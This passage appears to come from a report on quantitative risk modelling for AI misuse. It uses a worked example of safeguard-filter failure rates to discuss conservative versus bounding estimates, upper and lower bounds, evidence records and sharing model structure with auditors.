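| End state | An attack that causes more than $100 million in damage |
| Unit and exposure | Events per year, at 1,000 attempts a year |
| Conditions | The 2 percent success rate applies only to attackers who got past the filters |
| Dependence | Testers attacked both filters together, so the 1 percent failure rate includes shared misses |
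| Source of each number | Red-team tests for the filters, expert estimates for the later steps, with dates and the model version |
| Type of estimate | A central estimate, with a range |
| Omissions | Theft of the weights, and agents that act without an attacker |
| Reasons to update | A new model version, a public jailbreak or new evidence about attackers |

The type of estimate matters because analysts often make cautious assumptions without saying how cautious they are. The NRC glossary distinguishes a conservative analysis, which is less favourable than the expected outcome, from a bounding analysis, which is at least as bad as every credible outcome. For a human error, a conservative analyst might choose a probability that the true value is unlikely to exceed, while a bounding analyst would set the probability to 1. In the worked scenario, a conservative failure rate of 5 percent for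 the safeguards gives 0.05 severe harms a year, while the bounding assumption that they always fail gives 1 a year.

The purpose of an estimate should determine whether it is an upper or a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting a risk threshold may require upper bounds, whereas a lower bound may be enough for deciding which safeguard to improve. An estimate that leaves out some scenarios is closer to a lower bound, so a developer should not compare it directly with a legal limit.

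Workshop participants also wanted a record of the evidence for each assumption and the modeller's confidence in it. With that record, the modeller can see which numbers to revisit when something changes. Participants generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changes, rather than rely only on a fixed schedule. In the example, the modeller would need to re-estimate the 1 percent failure rate after a new jailbreak, but the 5 percent chance of severe damage might not change.

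Participants also suggested that sharing a risk model's structure may often be more useful than sharing its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. A developer could publish the boundary, the definitions and the formula, and show the numbers only to auditors. An auditor who believes that attackers who get past the filters succeed 10 percent of the time could then use that figure instead of 2 percent, which would raise the result to 0.05.
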